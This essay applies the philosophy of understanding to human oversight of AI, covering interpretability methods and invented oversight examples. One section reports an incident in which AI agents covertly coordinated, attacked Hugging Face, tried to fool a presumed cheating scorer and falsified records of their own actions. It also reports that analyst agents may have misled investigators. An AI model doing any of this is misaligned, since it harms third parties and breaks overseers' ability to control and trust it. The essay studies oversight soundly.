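# Understanding complex AI models as whole systems, and whether human oversight can rest on it

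## Knowing facts about a system and understanding the system

Philosophers use the term *objectual understanding* for the understanding of a whole thing or subject matter, such as a subway system, a legislature or a branch of physics. It takes more than knowing many separate facts about it. Stephen Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, compares two people's knowledge of the New York City subway. Paul knows a lot about the system, perhaps its history and its routes. Mary knows how it works, which for Grimm means knowing how its parts relate to and depend on one another. If a switch jams under Times Square, Mary can work out which trains will back up and which lines will have to carry the extra passengers, while Paul may have no idea.

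Being familiar with a system is not enough to understand it either. Someone who has commuted by subway for thirty years knows the subway in one ordinary sense, and a scholar who has never seen it can know it in another, by reading about it. Both could still lack Mary's understanding of it.

This old distinction has gained some practical importance with artificial intelligence. The engineers who build a large AI model can look up every number inside it, but they still cannot explain how it arrived at most of its answers. Companies and governments assign people to monitor such models and step in when something goes wrong. It is an open question whether those people need Mary's kind of understanding, and whether anyone can have it of a system that large.

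### Three kinds of understanding

The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig proposed a division in 2003 that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* still uses. Grimm's example sentences fit it:

- Understanding *that* something is so: Mary understands that her class starts in an hour.
- Understanding *why* something is so: Mary understands why the coffee spilled.
- Objectual understanding: Mary understands the New York City subway system.

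Understanding that something is so is very close to knowing it. "Mary understands that her class starts in an hour" means nearly the same as "Mary knows that her class starts in an hour." To Grimm, "understands" sounds only slightly more tentative, suggesting openness to correction.

Understanding why something happened is harder to define. In Grimm's example, a woman in a coffee shop knocks the table with her knee, and her cup tips over. If a reliable friend who saw it tells you that the knock spilled the coffee, you know the cause. But you may still be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled it, or whether it would have spilled with no knock at all. Someone who understands why the coffee spilled can answer a good range of these what-if questions.

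The coffee case is a little hard to appreciate because everyone already knows about cups and tables and easily fills in the answers. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Andrés Páez (2020) describes a man who lacks this kind of background knowledge. The man has heard many times, from serious newspapers and television programmes, that greenhouse gases are a main cause of global warming, so he knows why the earth is warming. But he has no basis for predicting what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after a volcanic eruption on the scale of Krakatoa, because he knows nothing about how the atmosphere works.

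Páez concludes, following a later argument of Grimm's, that understanding why is objectual understanding on a small scale, because understanding one event requires some understanding of the system in which it happened. If he is right, a parole officer who wants to understand why a model rated a prisoner as high-risk needs some understanding of the model, and a sentence of explanation attached to the rating is not enough by itself. Other philosophers distinguish the two kinds of understanding. Most of them hold that a person who is wrong about the cause of a fire does not understand why the house burned down, but that a person can understand a whole subject fairly well despite having some false beliefs about it.

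People can also know what something is for without knowing how it works. Psychologists call this functional understanding, and *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) lists it with objectual and explanatory understanding as kinds of understanding people may have of neural networks. Most chatbot users understand chatbots this way, as most passengers understand the subway.

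### How the topic returned to philosophy

Philosophers wrote little about understanding for much of the twentieth century, though Plato and Aristotle had cared about something like it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), several scholars now think that the two philosophers' word *episteme*, usually translated as "knowledge", is closer to "understanding", because it implied a systematic grasp of how things fit together. Modern theorists of knowledge instead asked what makes a single belief, such as the belief that it is raining, count as knowledge.

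Philosophers of science deliberately neglected the notion of understanding. Carl Hempel, whose work in the 1960s shaped the modern theory of scientific explanation, distrusted it because he took it to refer to a feeling. He pointed out that a bad explanation can remove a person's puzzlement and leave "a sense of having attained some understanding". Conspiracy theories, for example, are very effective at this. Science needs explanations that can be tested objectively, and a listener's satisfaction is not an objective test.

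Michael Friedman replied in 1974 that knowledge also has a psychological side, since it requires belief, yet few people conclude that knowledge is merely subjective. Thirty years later Henk de Regt distinguished the feeling of understanding from understanding and argued that a person can have either without the other. This answers Hempel's objection to the concept, but the danger he described remains whenever an AI system comes with an explanation that its users find satisfying.

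Three philosophers revived interest in understanding among theorists of knowledge around the turn of the century. Catherine Elgin argued that the great achievements of science and art often aim at understanding, and that a theory concerned only with knowledge cannot make sense of them. Linda Zagzebski, who came to the topic from the study of intellectual virtues, thought it one-sided to treat knowledge as the only good that an excellent mind pursues. Kvanvig argued that understanding is worth more than the truth and justification that go into it, and that this is not true of knowledge. Behind these views is the intuition that someone can know a great deal and understand very little, while the reverse is much harder to imagine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who memorizes facts from a textbook.

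### What a trained neural network is

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Its smallest unit, loosely modelled on a nerve cell and called a neuron, takes in some numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, and adds up the results. It then applies a simple fixed rule. A common rule turns negative totals into zero, so that the neuron's output is

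max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … + b)

where the w's are the weights and b is one more stored number. The weights and the b's are the network's *parameters*. Engineers arrange the neurons in *layers*, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Nothing in the arithmetic is beyond a schoolchild.

Most current language models are transformers, a design that adds a second kind of component, the *attention head*. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Attention heads then move information between tokens by computing, for each token, how much to take from each of the others. Some heads have a recognizable job. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) cites a 2019 study of BERT, an early language model, in which one head linked verbs to their direct objects and another linked nouns to their determiners (words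 such as "the"), with an accuracy above 75 percent on such relations. Heads and blocks of neurons pass on their results through a shared running total called the residual stream. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes each component as reading from that stream and adding its own output back. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

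Complex AI models can be too large for a person to inspect parameter by parameter. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) has put its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro online for anyone to download. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 49 billion of them to process each token. Reading all the parameters aloud at one per second would take a person about fifty thousand years.

Nobody chose those numbers one by one. In training, the network predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and a program compares the prediction with the actual token and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. DeepSeek ran the first stage of this process on 33 trillion tokens. Later stages used selected examples and rewards for success at tasks such as mathematics and coding. The developers write the procedure and choose the data. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse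 circuits* (2025) describes developers as designing the rules of training, while the specific behaviours emerge.

The people who make a neural network can understand quite well how they made it and still hardly understand the result, as Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than a hundred lines of code define a network that can learn to recognize objects in photographs, and students learn to follow that code in an ordinary course. Training then sets the network's millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight and every step of the computation, so in a sense they have a complete description. Yet Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody, themselves included, who felt they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

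Networks have grown enormously since 2019, and researchers have learned to interpret parts of them, but the general view of how well we understand them has changed less. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the technical paper behind OpenAI's post, opens with the statement that "we still understand very little about how they work".

Someone who has downloaded DeepSeek-V4-Pro is therefore in an extreme version of Paul's position. They have all the facts about the parts. Given enough hardware, they can even get an answer to almost any what-if question by changing a weight or an input and running the model again. But the computer produces the answer. The person learns one more fact and may be no better able to predict the next one.

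### Features, circuits and ablation

*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to do better by finding the internal parts and steps through which a network computes its outputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares this work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, which is the machine instructions a computer runs. The comparison is slightly optimistic, because someone wrote the compiled program's source code, while a trained network may never have had an equivalent.

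The field's basic vocabulary comes from *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of image-recognition networks, mainly InceptionV1. A *feature* is a pattern of activity inside a network that stands for something recognizable. In an early layer, they found neurons that each become active when the picture contains a curve at a particular orientation. When they rotated the picture, one such neuron became less active, and the neuron tuned to the next orientation became more active. In later layers, they found features for dog heads and car wheels.

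A feature can be spread across several neurons. Olah and colleagues define it as a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of the neurons' activities, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) keeps that definition. They don't equate features with single neurons because single neurons are often ambiguous. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, and Olah and colleagues found no hidden resemblance among the three. They suspect that networks fit more features into a layer than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

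A *circuit* is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one task. The dog-head feature, for instance, draws on earlier features for eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and the weights between them show how. OpenAI gives a complete small example from a language model trained on computer code. In the programming language Python, a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. The circuit that handles this has four steps:

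1. It records single and double quotation marks in separate channels of the residual stream.
2. Two neurons turn that record into two signals, one for the presence of any quotation mark and one for its type.
3. An attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark, passing over the text in between, and copies the second signal to the end of the text.
4. The model predicts the matching mark.

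Researchers check an account like this with *ablation*, which means switching a part off and seeing what changes. OpenAI's team found that the circuit still closed the quotation correctly when they removed everything else, and that the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. Anyone who has followed the four steps can predict what will happen if the opening mark changes. This is the kind of knowledge Mary has of the subway, but of a much smaller system. The researchers had also made the job easier by forcing most of the model's weights to zero during training so that it would be less tangled. The model is far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and large parts of it remain unexplained.

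Ablation matters because appearances inside a network can mislead. Several attention heads may become active together because the same input drives them all, yet contribute almost nothing to the result. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) therefore reserves the word "circuit" for a group of heads whose removal harms task performance substantially, and clearly more than removing randomly chosen heads does. The study also followed models through training and found that a head's attention pattern did not reliably show whether the model needed it. At one stage, heads that link each token to the previous one already showed a sharp pattern, but removing them did no measurable harm. Another type of head was doing necessary work about two billion training tokens before its characteristic pattern appeared.

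### Who oversees an AI system

Human oversight means that a person monitors an AI system and can intervene when it goes wrong. Some laws now require this. The people who do it have very different jobs.

The *operator* works with a system already in use, such as a doctor who receives a suggested diagnosis or a parole officer who receives a risk score. Operators handle one case after another, often in a hurry, and usually see the model's inputs and outputs. They can disregard the output or ask for a second opinion. Páez observes that nobody expects them to acquire a computer scientist's expertise, and that their understanding of a model will never be comparable to a specialist's. He adds that AI researchers have tended to build explanations that suit themselves.

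The *outside auditor* examines a system on behalf of a regulator, a customer or the public. An auditor may have considerable technical skill but little time, and depends on what the developer agrees to show. Sometimes the auditor can only question the model and record its answers. When a company publishes the model's parameters, as DeepSeek has done, an auditor can also examine its internals and run ablations.

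The developer's own safety staff have more means of oversight than anyone else. They can inspect a model's parameters and training data, test it before anyone else uses it, and argue for retraining it or holding it back. Interpretability research is aimed largely at them. In one post, OpenAI lists better oversight and early warning of unsafe behaviour among the goals of this research. It also acknowledges there that mechanistic interpretability has so far been less immediately useful than reading the reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

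A passenger can pull the emergency brake without understanding the subway, and a doctor can reject an AI model's diagnosis that the scan plainly contradicts without knowing what attention heads are. Other failures have no such visible sign, and it is less clear what evidence an overseer could use to detect them. Do any of these people need to understand the system they oversee the way Mary understands the subway, and if so, can they?

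## What is understood: parts that depend on one another

When Mary understands the subway, what she understands could be the tracks and trains themselves or her mental picture of them. The difference matters for AI because people learn about a trained network through diagrams, measurements and written explanations. Someone can master all of these and still be wrong about the network.

As Grimm points out, Paul could also know a lot about Congress, or about hydrodynamics (the physics of moving liquids), and still lack Mary's kind of understanding. Grimm says people can know how a railway, a legislature or a branch of physics works because each is a structure that a person can work, roughly as one works a lever. Each has "moving parts", meaning parts that can take on different values. A switch can be open or jammed, a bill can have sixty votes or two hundred, and water in a pipe can speed up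 or slow down. An alphabetical list of the stations has no moving parts in this sense.

### The thing and the picture of the thing

Grimm considers three views of what Mary understands. The first is that she understands the concrete structure, with its tracks, cars and switch boxes. The second is that she understands an abstract representation of it, such as a model or a set of equations describing how the parts depend on one another. The third is that understanding sometimes has a concrete object and sometimes an abstract one.

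He doesn't settle the matter, but he sees two advantages in the abstract view. First, people can understand Greek mythology, or the old theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, even though neither Zeus nor phlogiston exists. Second, people sometimes call a person's understanding inaccurate, which makes sense if what is understood is a representation, but not if it is a physical system such as a subway.

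Neither point seems decisive. In his encyclopedia entry, Grimm reports a distinction that the philosopher John Greco drew in 2014 between the object of understanding and its *vehicle*, the representation through which a person understands it. A good map of Midtown Manhattan is normally a vehicle, and the streets are the object. Likewise, a driver who glances at the fuel gauge forms a belief about the fuel and rarely thinks about the gauge itself. With this distinction, we can say that Mary's vehicle is inaccurate but the subway is still what she understands or fails to understand.

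The phlogiston case has a similar answer, because the phlogiston theory and heat are different objects of understanding. Finnur Dellsén points out in *Beyond Explanation* that a person can understand the theory perfectly and have only a limited understanding of heat. Grimm's own later view fits this better than the abstract view does. In *Understanding and Transparency* (2015), Grimm argues that the object of understanding is the dependence relations, and that people represent them with mental maps.

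A circuit diagram of a neural network is a vehicle for understanding the network, and so is a proxy model, a simpler model that engineers build to imitate an opaque one so that people can follow it. An overseer may understand the diagram or the proxy well while knowing little about the network, just as a driver can read a stuck fuel gauge correctly without knowing how much fuel is left. Ablation, which disables parts of the network to see what changes, is one way to check whether the diagram or proxy reflects how the network works.

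### Writing the dependence down

Grimm borrows his way of drawing dependence from the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who calls such drawings causal maps. Mathematicians call them *directed graphs*. Each node is a variable, something that can take different values, and an arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first.

His map of the coffee shop has five nodes: the time of day (T), the music (M), the colour of the cup (C), the woman's knee (K) and the spill (S). It has only one arrow, K → S. If K is 1 when the knee nudges the table and 0 when it doesn't, and S is 1 when the coffee spills and 0 when it stays in the cup, the whole map comes down to one equation:

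S = K

The missing arrows show what does not depend on what, so anyone who has grasped the map knows that different music would not have prevented the spill. Dellsén counts this "negative" information as part of a good model, alongside the positive information about what depends on what. The map also omits some conditions that the spill depended on. The nudge would not have spilled a cup glued to the table, but Grimm is inclined to leave out the absence of glue and let the context determine what belongs in the background.

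A second map, which Grimm takes from Gopnik and her colleagues, has six nodes and six arrows. The letters stand for nothing in particular, and S no longer means the spill:

Z → S, Y → S, S → R, S → X, Y → X, X → W

A *structural equation* gives a node's value in terms of the nodes whose arrows lead into it. The arrows determine which nodes appear in each equation but not how those nodes' values are combined, so simple sums can serve as an illustration. Z and Y get their values from outside the system.

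| Node | Equation | At the start | Z raised to 2 | S forced to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | from outside | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | from outside | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S | Z + Y | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| R | 2S | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| X | S + Y | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| W | 3X | 9 | 12 | 3 |

The last column comes from replacing the equation for S with S = 0 and leaving the other equations unchanged, which is the same operation as ablating part of a neural network. Z and Y keep their values because they don't depend on S. R falls to zero, while X and W only shrink, because Y affects X directly as well as through S.

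The example also shows why watching a system is not enough to learn what causes what. Forcing R to zero would change nothing else on the map, but R and X rise and fall together whenever Z changes, so an observer might conclude that R drives X.

Causation is the most familiar kind of dependence, but Grimm prefers the broader word because it also covers how a whole depends on its parts. Dellsén gives the example of Xanthippe, who became a widow when Socrates died. Her widowhood depended on his death, but arguably his death did not cause it the way a nudge causes a spill. Similarly, a feature spread across several neurons in a neural network depends on those neurons because it consists of a mixture of their activities, so no signal has to travel from them to it.

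Maps of real systems quickly become unmanageable. Grimm sketches one for the US House of Representatives, which would have to show what it takes to propose a bill or an amendment, who may speak and when, and how members form committees and choose leaders. He admits that an accurate version would be enormously complicated. Even that version would have nodes for committees and votes rather than for every conversation in the corridors. Anyone who maps a language model must similarly choose whether to use single neurons, features or larger components as nodes.

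### Relations in the world or coherence among beliefs

For Grimm, Greco and Dellsén, the arrows stand for relations that hold whether or not anyone has thought about them. Dellsén gives the most explicit definition, on which a person understands a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a "sufficiently accurate and comprehensive dependency model" of it, or of the parts that matter in the context. The more accurate and comprehensive the model, the better they understand the phenomenon. Dellsén leaves open what relation a mind must have to a model to "grasp" it.

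Other philosophers think the connections hold between a person's beliefs. In passages that Grimm quotes in his encyclopedia entry, J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon describe objectual understanding as grasping the relations that make the propositions about a subject cohere, and Kvanvig speaks of explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information. Coherence is a relation between beliefs or statements, not between physical things such as trains and switches.

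The philosopher Jaegwon Kim observed that Hempel's theory also places explanation within the knower's knowledge rather than in the reality that knowledge describes. On that theory, we explain why a metal bar rusted by deriving the statement that it rusted from a general law and statements about the metal and the damp air.

The coherence view has some merit. A person whose beliefs about the subway contradict one another doesn't understand the subway, and memorizing more facts about it won't help. But a coherent story can be false. Grimm imagines a shaman in a coffee shop who believes he made a cup fall by willing it. People have always humoured him, so he has good, though misleading, reasons to believe in his powers. He can even answer a what-if question, saying that the cup would have stayed upright had he not willed it to fall.

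Grimm grants that the shaman has *subjective understanding*, which means grasping a representation that fits one's other beliefs. The shaman lacks *objective understanding*, which also requires the representation to be more or less correct.

An overseer can easily end up in his position. Suppose a hospital physician monitors a model that screens chest X-rays for pneumonia, and she believes it responds to shadows in the lungs. In fact it responds to a small mark left on the images by the portable scanner, which the hospital uses for its sickest patients. For months the alarms pick out people with shadowed lungs, so her belief fits everything she sees. On Grimm's account, this coherence gives her only subjective understanding, because she thinks the shadows cause the alarms when the mark does. The first time a nurse uses the portable scanner on a healthy patient, the model will raise an alarm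 that the physician had no reason to expect.

Kvanvig's 2003 account does not commit him to saying that she understands the model, because it also requires the information to be true. He and Grimm disagree about coherent stories that are true by luck. In one of Kvanvig's cases, a reader's dyslexia miraculously turns the false statements in a history book into true ones, and he holds that the reader can come to understand the history. Grimm finds this hard to believe and compares it to reading animal entrails and, once in a million times, happening to identify a real cause. He thinks that understanding also requires a reliable connection between a person's grasp and the world. Grimm seems to be right, at least for oversight, because a physician whose story about this month's model is true by luck has nothing to warn her that it may no longer hold when the manufacturer replaces the model.

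The views also suggest different ways of checking one's own understanding. A person can test for coherence by thinking, but to check her beliefs against the model, the physician would have to cover the mark and run the image again. Linda Zagzebski once wrote that nobody can understand something without understanding that they understand it. Grimm argues that we can learn much less by reflection about whether we understand, and the physician's case supports him. She would know that something was wrong if her beliefs about the model contradicted one another, but she can conclude much less from the fact that they fit together.

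### Whether objectual understanding is a kind of its own

Perhaps Mary's understanding of the subway is just her understanding of why various things happen on it. Kvanvig holds that, in general, we cannot reduce the understanding of a large body of information to explanatory concepts. Kareem Khalifa (2013), in *Is understanding explanatory or objectual?*, argues that Kvanvig fails to establish this and proposes a framework for making the reduction. Khalifa had already claimed (quoted by Páez) that the theory of scientific explanation can capture every philosophically relevant idea about scientific understanding "without loss".

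On a view like Khalifa's, Mary understands the subway because she knows enough correct explanations, such as why trains back up behind a jammed switch and why the crowd then moves to another line. Anna Elisabeth Höhl, in *Scientific Understanding*, likewise argues that understanding and explanation cannot be separated. The view is also attractive in practice because an examiner can test for this knowledge by asking for the explanations.

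Dellsén replies that people can improve their model of a phenomenon without learning an explanation of any part of it. Learning that one thing does not depend on another seems to be a clear example. An auditor who establishes that a parole model's ratings do not depend on a prisoner's religion has learned something about how the model works, but not why any prisoner received a particular rating.

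A defender of the reduction could answer that scientists normally establish an explanation by ruling out its rivals, as Khalifa emphasizes, so the auditor's finding would be part of knowing the right explanation well. This answer works if she later finds that explanation. But even if she never does, she seems to understand the model a little better than before, and this is easier to explain on Dellsén's account.

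Páez takes another example from Peter Lipton. A person who watches an orrery, a mechanical model of the planets, may come to understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, but be unable to put the explanation into words. The example refutes the reduction only if an explanation has to be something a person can state. Someone who counts unspoken knowledge of causes as having an explanation can accept the example and keep the reduction, so the dispute is partly about the word "explanation".

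Grimm questions the division itself. A person who understands why the cup spilled rather than stayed upright sees what that difference depended on, and so has a small map. According to Grimm, the map of the House of Representatives has more arrows, and the person wants to understand the whole map rather than one of its nodes. He regards this as a difference of degree.

He may also be closer to Khalifa than this suggests. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* discusses the view, which goes back at least to Aristotle, that learning the cause of an eclipse takes us from knowing that it occurred to understanding why it did. Dellsén reads Grimm and Greco as holding a broad version of this view, in which "cause" covers anything that something depends on. He notes that anyone with that much knowledge would seem to have an explanation too.

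Carter and Gordon want to keep the two kinds of understanding apart because they think only the understanding of wide subject matters is especially valuable. Anyone can see that a tumble-dryer isn't working because it is unplugged, and seeing this is not much of an intellectual achievement. But a difference of degree can explain the difference in value, since it is easier to learn one dependency than a thousand.

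### How much of a model one decision involves

The tumble-dryer example also bears on Páez's argument that understanding a single decision takes some understanding of the model behind it. In the dryer's case, one needs to understand almost nothing about the machine beyond the fact that it needs electricity.

How much a person needs to understand for one decision depends on how the parts connect. On the six-node map, understanding the value of R requires S, Z and Y but not X or W, while understanding W requires everything except R. A transformer looks more like the second case, because its components add their results to a shared running total and every output depends on many earlier components. Ablation sometimes greatly reduces the number of components a person needs to understand, as it did for the circuit that closes quotation marks. So even if Páez's conclusion is true, the amount a parole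 officer would have to learn could be anywhere from small to impossibly large.

LIME, a tool that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, makes many changes to an input and records how the model's decision shifts, without examining the computation in between. With such a tool, the officer might find that a prisoner's score rises when she lowers the age by two years. Páez argues that this is not genuine counterfactual reasoning, which he says draws on knowledge of how the model works. He thinks the user is only generalizing from weak evidence.

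This seems too strict. Earlier in the same paper, Páez describes adjusting a lever or an input variable and watching the result as a way of beginning to understand a system. The officer who changes the age has learned about a real dependence, but she doesn't know how far it extends. Suppose someone experiments on the six-node map by changing Z and watching W, while Y happens to stay at 1. The results will fit the formula W = 3Z + 6. If Y then rises to 2, the formula will be off by 6. The experimenter couldn't have anticipated this from the earlier results without knowing that Y is on the map.

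### Which system an overseer has to understand

An overseer must also decide where the system ends. Dellsén observes that a physician, a psychologist and an ecologist would each mean something different by understanding human mating, because the context determines which parts matter. An overseer of AI could draw the boundary in at least three places.

The narrowest definition of the system covers the trained network, whose parts are its neurons, attention heads, features and circuits. A broader definition covers the product people use, which also includes the developer's standing instructions, tools such as a web browser, filters that block dangerous requests, and the users themselves. The same network can behave very differently in two products.

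The widest boundary encloses a group of *agents*, which are copies of a model that work through a task step by step using tools. The agents are the nodes, and the arrows between them include messages, shared files and competition for the same resources. An incident in July 2026 showed how hard such a system can be to understand, even afterwards and with the developer's help.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, intending them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages in an internal store of software packages. Around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later invited three outside investigators to its offices for six days in total. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities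 and behaviour, and one from the safety organization Redwood Research. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Their seven questions included which models had taken part, what instructions the agents had received, how the agents had reasoned and collaborated, and whether they had tried to conceal what they did. The investigators had two main records to work from. One contained 1.2 million entries from the message board. The other contained about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. They had a great many facts about the agents, as Paul has about the subway, and had to work out the dependences themselves:

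- Most of the board's entries were fragments of files. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.
- They traced messages to the agents that had written them and the agents that had read them. These were the arrows of the map.
- An arrow needs a direction, and the transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The investigators developed a way to estimate the times and checked it against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for twenty actions.
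- They had to find out what the nodes were. The word PHASEONE kept appearing, and they took it for a stage in some project. Only on their third visit did they learn that it was an agent's name.

That last mistake concerned one of the most influential agents on the board. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments there, and the agents that received them often delegated parts of the work to others. In the investigators' random sample of thirty agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to it.

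Agents ran experiments to help the others, even though those experiments were likely to ruin their own tasks. An overseer who read only one agent's transcript might see the agent breaking its own equipment for no apparent reason. METR believes the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

Much of this activity also depended on the agents' assumption that an automatic scorer would inspect their transcripts for cheating. The agents, who had read the published paper about ExploitGym, spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have got perfect scores by handing in answers they had already worked out. A diagram of OpenAI's equipment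 would not have shown the scorer, so to explain what the agents did, the investigators had to include the false assumption as part of the system.

Their account still has gaps. They estimate that they had records of a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions, although every case the investigators found was a small test. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and METR does not know why. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These analyst agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR could not rule out that they had deliberately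 misled the investigators. In Greco's terms, a model that took part in the incident also produced much of the vehicle through which people understood it.

The investigators could establish much of what happened but had fewer ways to test what would have happened under different conditions. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so nobody could rerun it. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR thinks such filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside the scope of the investigation. So was the question of how training had produced the behaviour, which would have required studying the network itself. An answer would be valuable but would not replace the map of the group of agents. Someone who understood the network completely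 but didn't know that the agents shared a software store would have had little reason to expect a message board.

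## What it is to grasp how a system works

A person can have an accurate map of a system, believe every arrow on it, and still be unable to use it. Philosophers say such a person has not *grasped* the map. The word is a metaphor, and few of them have tried to say exactly what it means. Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, knew of only three serious attempts, one of them Grimm's.

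Grimm compares mental grasping to physical grasping. We grasp a baseball by taking hold of it, and a simple set of levers by moving one and seeing what else moves. He thinks mental grasping resembles working the levers. Grasping how the parts of a system depend on one another means being able to anticipate whether and how a change in one part will change the others. Grimm calls this "something like a modal sense or ability", where "modal" means concerned with what could happen as well as what does.

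The listener in the coffee shop may lack this ability after hearing from a friend that the knock caused the spill. Grimm claims only that such listeners can lack it, not that they usually do. A listener who has it has done some mental work beyond believing the friend.

The philosopher James Woodward describes understanding as the ability to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" Grimm treats this as another way of stating his own idea. In later work, summarized in his encyclopedia entry, he connects this ability with his maps of nodes and arrows. He calls the maps "mobile" because each one covers many possible states of the system. He argues that a mind must be mobile too to take up such a map, able to change the value at one node and follow the consequences along the arrows. Someone who has memorized the map as a picture can redraw it but can't trace the effects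 of a change.

Grasping a theory of how a system works is different from believing it. A historian of chemistry can work out what the phlogiston theory predicts about a candle in a closed jar without accepting the theory. Many people accept that general relativity is correct but could not use it to predict anything.

### An alarm that depends on the nurses

An invented example shows how useful this ability is to an overseer. Suppose a hospital ward has an automatic alarm for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A computer gives each patient 2 points for a fever and 3 points if anyone has ordered a lactate test, a blood test that helps doctors assess suspected sepsis. The test's result doesn't affect the score. The alarm sounds at 3 points or more. On this ward, nurses order the test only when they are worried about a patient.

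Let F, T and W each be 1 or 0, for whether the patient has a fever, whether someone has ordered the test, and whether a nurse is worried. Then

T = W

score = 2F + 3T

Tom and Ruth both oversee the alarm. Both know the points, the threshold, the nurses' habit and the *hit rate*, the share of patients with sepsis for whom the alarm sounds. In a typical month the ward has 1,000 patients, 50 of them with sepsis. The nurses worry about 100 patients, including 40 of those 50. The alarm sounds for the same 100, so its hit rate is 80 percent.

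Ruth has put these facts together. A fever alone gives 2 points, which is too few to set off the alarm, and a test order alone gives 3, which is enough. So a fever never affects whether the alarm sounds. It sounds when a nurse was already worried, and the 80 percent measures how well the nurses notice sepsis. Tom has never worked this out. He thinks the computer is good at detecting sepsis because it has caught most cases so far.

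Then the hospital decides to give every patient the test on arrival.

| | Nurses choose whom to test | Everyone tested |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 100 | 1,000 |
| Alarms | 100 | 1,000 |
| Alarms for patients with sepsis | 40 | 50 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 100% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 40% | 5% |

Ruth could have filled in the last column beforehand. The new policy replaces T = W with T = 1, so every patient scores at least 3 and sets off the alarm. Tom expects about 100 alarms a month because there have always been about 100. He sees no reason in the records to expect anything else, since in every past month patients were tested exactly when nurses were worried about them. When the policy takes effect, the number he has been watching rises to 100 percent, and if he watches nothing else, he will conclude that the alarm has improved.

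Ruth can also answer questions that nobody has asked her yet. If the nurses trust the alarm so much that they wait for it before ordering a test, it will never sound, because no patient can score more than 2 without a test. If the hospital keeps testing everyone and raises the threshold to 4 to reduce the noise, the alarm will sound for every patient with a fever and nobody else, so a thermometer would work just as well.

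Grimm asks, about his own account, how knowing what a system would do in other circumstances helps us understand it as it is, but he sets the question aside. Ruth's case suggests an answer. She can say what would happen under a different policy because she has seen what makes the alarm sound under the present one.

### Other accounts of grasping

Alison Hills describes grasping as *cognitive control*. On her view, someone who understands why something is so has control of the relationship between it and its reason, and can use that relationship to draw conclusions. A person could accept on someone's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a dim idea of how the two are connected. That person's belief would be correct, but they could draw few conclusions from it.

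Hills's notion of control is close to Grimm's mental lever-pulling, but she includes giving an explanation among the abilities of someone who understands. Grimm allows that a person can understand something without being able to explain it. Suppose a nurse with thirty years on the ward feels sure that universal testing will ruin the alarm but can't say why. If she would also be right about a good range of other changes, she seems to have grasped how the alarm works. She would still have trouble persuading the hospital to drop the plan, so an overseer has good reason to want the ability to explain as well.

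Wilkenfeld (2013) argues in *Understanding as representation manipulability* that a person who understands something has a mental representation of it that they could manipulate in useful ways. The manipulation is mental, but whether a representation counts as understanding depends on its practical effects. Different people may therefore need different representations of the same thing. An electrician who can trace every wire in the alarm and fix it when it breaks has a useful representation of it, but that representation would not help someone decide whom to test.

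Michael Strevens gives a narrower account in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024). He says that to grasp a property is to be able to recognize instances of it, and that people grasp it better the more accurately they do this and the greater the variety of instances they can recognize. In one of his examples, models in population biology often assume that animals mate at random. When the animals actually mate with their neighbours, biologists may keep the assumption and correct for it by entering a smaller number than the real population, called the effective population. Strevens imagines a student who memorizes the formulas for this number and the conditions for using each one. The student answers the standard exam questions correctly and even knows the right explanations, but has no idea why anyone would put a false population size into a model, and is lost when a case matches none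 of the formulas.

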